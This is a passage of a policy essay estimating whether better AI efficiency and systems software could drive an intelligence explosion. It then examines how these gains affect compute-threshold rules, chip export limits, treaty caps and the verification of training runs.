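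Tadepalli therefore divides progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of research AI produces per unit of inference compute on those tasks, so getting better at a task it can already do counts as efficiency. An intelligence explosion needs both to grow fast enough, and the slower one sets the pace. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest, which holds up the research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with less compute for each.

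Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*. For efficiency, it is a ratio of two growth rates:

efficiency returns = yearly growth in efficiency ÷ yearly growth in research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Both rates use natural logarithms, so 0.92 means efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli estimates capability returns from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The result is 3.45, well above the threshold.

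Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of cases had both returns above 1. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases.

On this view, software that only makes existing models cheaper to run matters more than it first appears to, because it improves the side that is more likely to hold AI back. A 2.5-fold gain in serving speed would equal a year of efficiency progress at Tadepalli's rate. But such software could not produce an explosion alone, however fast it became, because it doesn't add to the tasks that AI can do. A company can also use better systems software to train a larger model, which can raise capability too.

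The estimate of 1.07 may be too high because gains from systems software have a ceiling. Half the weight in Tadepalli's efficiency rate comes from inference prices, which fell 3.2-fold a year when adjusted for cheaper hardware. Faster kernels and better batching contributed to that fall, as did better models. Suppose serving software contributed a factor of 1.3 a year, roughly the limit inferred from prices for the weakest models, and that this contribution ran out. Efficiency growth would fall from 0.92 to about 0.79, and the returns from 1.07 to 0.92. A modest amount of temporary progress in the data is therefore enough to move the central estimate just below the threshold, though the intervals are too wide to rule out an explosion.

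Tadepalli leaves out compute for experiments, so his model can't show whether a shortage of it would stop an explosion or how much of that shortage faster kernels would relieve. He calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than all the other inputs combined. Forecasters would also need to know how much of that rate comes from kernels and serving engines. AI companies could measure this by running an old model on the same chips with each new version of their software.

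## What does it imply for rules based on compute?

Better systems software makes a training-FLOP threshold cheaper to reach but doesn't change the amount of arithmetic needed to reach it. It weakens limits on chips, because developers can get more training out of the chips they are allowed to have. This effect is bounded because utilization can't exceed 100%. Gains in algorithmic efficiency weaken both kinds of rule and have no known bound.

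### Thresholds in training FLOP

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model has systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is that capable. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, but can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

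California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their compute thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. California counts both integer and floating-point operations, and includes those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The number of chips needed to reach a threshold follows from the formula for training FLOP:

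chips = threshold ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × time)

For a run of 100 days on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, rented at $2 per chip-hour, this gives:

| Utilization | Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP | Rent for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5,800 | 58,000 | $278 million |
| 40% | 2,900 | 29,000 | $139 million |
| 80% | 1,450 | 14,500 | $69 million |

Cheaper hardware has the same effect. At the rate of chip improvement Epoch AI measured, raising utilization from 40% to 80% saves as much as 1.7 years of hardware progress does, but the saving happens only once.

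As the price of training compute falls, more developers cross the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶, with the number growing faster each year. Regulators would have more models to supervise, but keeping chips busier does not make a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP more capable.

As algorithmic efficiency improves, a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability. If efficiency triples each year, a developer can match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP after about 2.1 years. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would then no longer apply to new models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

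### Limits on chips

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100, that is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A 2026 version of the rules set thresholds at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both figures describe the hardware alone, so a buyer with better software gets more training from a chip with the same rating. DeepSeek's work on the H800 is the best-known example.

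Other rules require companies to register large clusters. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, covered clusters in a single data center with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, about as much as 100,000 H100s. Such a cluster performs 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization and twice as much at 80%.

Proposals for international treaties go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and requiring approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Countries would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into facilities open to inspectors. Smaller clusters could stay unmonitored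 because they would need years to reach the banned amount.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the limits in other proposals, including those by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, which cap the speed of any cluster. If these caps refer to peak speed in 16 bits, the time that the largest permitted cluster would need for a banned run depends heavily on software:

| Proposal | Banned training run | Cap on cluster speed | Time at 40% utilization | Time at 80% |
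|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 7.9 years | 4.0 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 9.5 months | 4.8 months |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s without monitoring | 5.0 years | 2.5 years |

If developers reached 80% utilization, Scher and colleagues' limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to eight for a banned training run to still take five years. At 100% utilization, it would have to fall to about six. A treaty could assume from the start that every chip runs at its peak, so that higher utilization could never weaken the cap. But inspectors would then have to monitor more small clusters than is necessary with today's software.

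No fixed margin can cover algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so the smallest cluster that needs monitoring would shrink just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

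### Which operations count?

Lawmakers have to decide how to count operations on short numbers. If a 4-bit operation counted as a quarter of a 16-bit one, a developer could perform almost 4 × 10²⁶ 4-bit operations without crossing a threshold of 10²⁶, and with a good training recipe would lose little quality. The Commission avoids this by counting operations in all formats equally. Scher and colleagues would also count every operation on short numbers in full, but would count a 32-bit operation as two.

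Chip ratings follow the opposite convention. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000 in 16, 8 or 4 bits, because its peak speed doubles whenever the number of bits halves. A cap in TPP therefore allows the same number of chips after developers learn to train in shorter formats, although those chips can then do up to four times as many operations. Scher and colleagues' proposal uses TPP to rate clusters. Under it, a developer who moved from 16 to 8 bits and still reached 40% of the higher peak would need two and a half years for a banned run instead of five.

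Reinforcement learning and generated data make it harder to decide which compute counts as training compute. The European Commission's guidelines include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. In their example, a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts. If the same model generates the samples and learns from the ten that are kept, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generation and 6 for training, generation accounts for 77% of the total compute. Industry critics want the compute for generating data excluded, because much of that data never reaches the final training run.

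When companies count a model's official compute, they can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, to train a larger model whose outputs they use for distillation, and to run experiments that help only through what people learn from them. The exemption for experiments matters most for systems software, because a training method found through extra experiments makes the next model more capable without increasing its official compute.

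Modified models can also fall outside these rules. A company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. A company that applied similar reinforcement learning to someone else's model would be far below the threshold.

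None of the legal thresholds that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews attaches duties to inference. Yet a company can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason longer, and doubling the speed of the serving software provides twice as many tokens for the same money. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether thresholds should include post-training and inference. Including inference would be difficult because a developer can't know before release how much reasoning its customers will pay for.

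Estimates of compute can be wrong even when the definition is agreed. The Commission lets developers estimate compute from chip-hours and utilization, or from the model's size and the amount of data, and accepts an error of up to 30%. A developer could exceed that margin by applying its pre-training utilization to chips that spend much of their time generating text.

### Checking the figures

Regulators mostly have to trust what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to verify those figures or detect undeclared runs.

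Treaty inspectors would need stronger evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one method, compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a banned run. The last step requires an assumption about how efficiently software uses the chips. If 5% of the chip-hours on 10,000 H100s are unexplained, over a year they amount to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization, but 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 80%. Inspectors who assumed 40% could miss a run above 10²⁵ FLOP. An operator with secret, faster kernels could also declare more hours for a permitted job than it needs and use the rest for a banned run.

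Training runs spread over distant sites are another problem. A FLOP threshold applies wherever the chips are, but a rule that covers only large clusters works only if the chips are in one place. At 40% utilization, a cluster of 16 H100s performs 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year. Five such clusters could reach the amount of compute that Scher and colleagues would ban within a year, if dividing the work did not slow it down. Their proposal therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second or work together on the same job. The speed test alone would not be enough, since researchers have already trained a small model over links of 100 megabits per second.

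Scher and colleagues would also limit each unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. Standard training takes 16 bytes per parameter, so a cluster could hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters. But software that moves the optimizer's numbers to the server's ordinary memory leaves only 4 bytes per parameter on the chips, so the same cluster could hold up to 320 billion. The limit would have to cover all of the server's memory to prevent this.

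*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. It recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for hidden buildings, and considers it promising to restrict how much data can leave a group of chips. At 8,000 tokens per second per chip and 4 bytes per token, 128 chips need about 33 megabits per second to send out their answers. Sending one copy of a 72-billion-parameter model in 16 bits over such a link would take almost ten hours. That rules out exchanging gradients at every step, but a training method that sends compressed updates at long intervals might still work. Whoever sets the limit would therefore have to assume the best available training software. Most of the verification methods also still need years of development.

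### Who benefits from efficiency?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that cheaper training spreads capabilities and also helps the leading developers stay ahead. In their model, developers buy computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. Getting more operations per dollar, or more performance per operation, has two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given performance, and the performance effect lets every developer reach a higher performance for the same money. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, for example, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

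Systems software increases the amount of compute a developer gets for its money. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, a developer that spends $10 million gets 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one that spends $100 million gets 7.2 × 10²⁵. If both raise utilization to 80%, the smaller developer crosses the EU threshold with 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the larger one crosses the American threshold with 1.4 × 10²⁶. The larger developer still has ten times as much compute, so it will probably encounter any new capability first, including a dangerous one.

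Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to extend their lead because they increase their spending fastest and keep their best methods secret. OpenAI described the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Smaller developers catch up only where extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend that governments concentrate on the largest developers and use the time before others catch up to prepare defenses.

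Some systems software spreads faster than these secret methods. Anyone can download PyTorch, Megatron-LM or vLLM, and Nvidia soon added many of FlashAttention-4's techniques to its own library. Companies keep other code private, such as the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved for Gemini. Some software, such as code for recovering from failures on 100,000 chips, is useful only to the largest developers even when they publish it, because few companies have that many chips. Such software mainly extends the leaders' advantage.

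The ceiling on utilization limits that advantage. A leader at 60% utilization has little room left to improve, while a follower at 20% can still triple its output. The advantage from secret training methods has no comparable limit. AI agents that write kernels may narrow the gap in systems software further, since small companies can rent them too.

### Changing the rules

The simplest response is to adjust the thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that better algorithms would soon make any fixed number outdated, so regulators need the power to revise it quickly. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and must do so when technology requires it. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the technical body could immediately change thresholds for 30 days in an emergency.

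It is hard to decide which way to move the thresholds. Cheaper training brings in more developers, which is a reason to raise a threshold, but better algorithms make smaller runs more capable, which is a reason to lower it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ after three years to cover the same capability, and would then apply to many small companies. Higher utilization calls for no change unless the regulator also wants to keep the number of covered developers small. Frequent revisions would make it harder for companies to plan, since a run could become subject to new duties partway through.

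Capability tests address the risk more directly. The Commission can already designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, and tests may miss dangerous abilities afterward. Compute is known in advance, which is why *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that it is useful as a first filter despite its flaws. Using compute to select models for testing seems better than relying on compute or tests alone.

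Rules based on training cost are more vulnerable to improvements in systems software. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At the prices used above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $139 million at 40% utilization and $69 million at 80%, so better software alone could have brought the run below the bill's cost threshold. A revenue test avoids this problem but can miss a new company that uses investors' money to train a large model before it has many customers.

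Regulators could also require developers to report achieved compute, with the number and type of chips, hours, utilization and number format. They could then compare the total calculated from these figures with an independent estimate based on the model's parameters and training tokens. For example, a run on 30,000 chips for 100 days, at a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, comes to 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilization and 1.04 × 10²⁶ at 40%. The second estimate would show which is right. Companies may object that these figures would reveal their costs to competitors, and regulators would still need some way to check both estimates. The reports would be most useful for rules on chips, because they would show how much training a permitted cluster can do.

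The most drastic proposal is to restrict the software itself. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances general AI or undermines verification, and would allow only approved methods in training runs above 10²² FLOP. Their definition of frontier methods includes parallelism strategies. They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that capabilities would otherwise keep rising through better algorithms. They think checking compliance would be possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

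That argument is weaker for systems software than for algorithms. Much of the code is already public, companies and scientists use it for permitted work, and AI agents can write more of it. A treaty could also get most of the benefit of banning faster kernels by assuming full utilization when it sets its caps. The case for restricting software for training over slow links is stronger, because this software helps a developer hide a banned run by spreading it across many small sites, and no allowance for utilization can make up for that.
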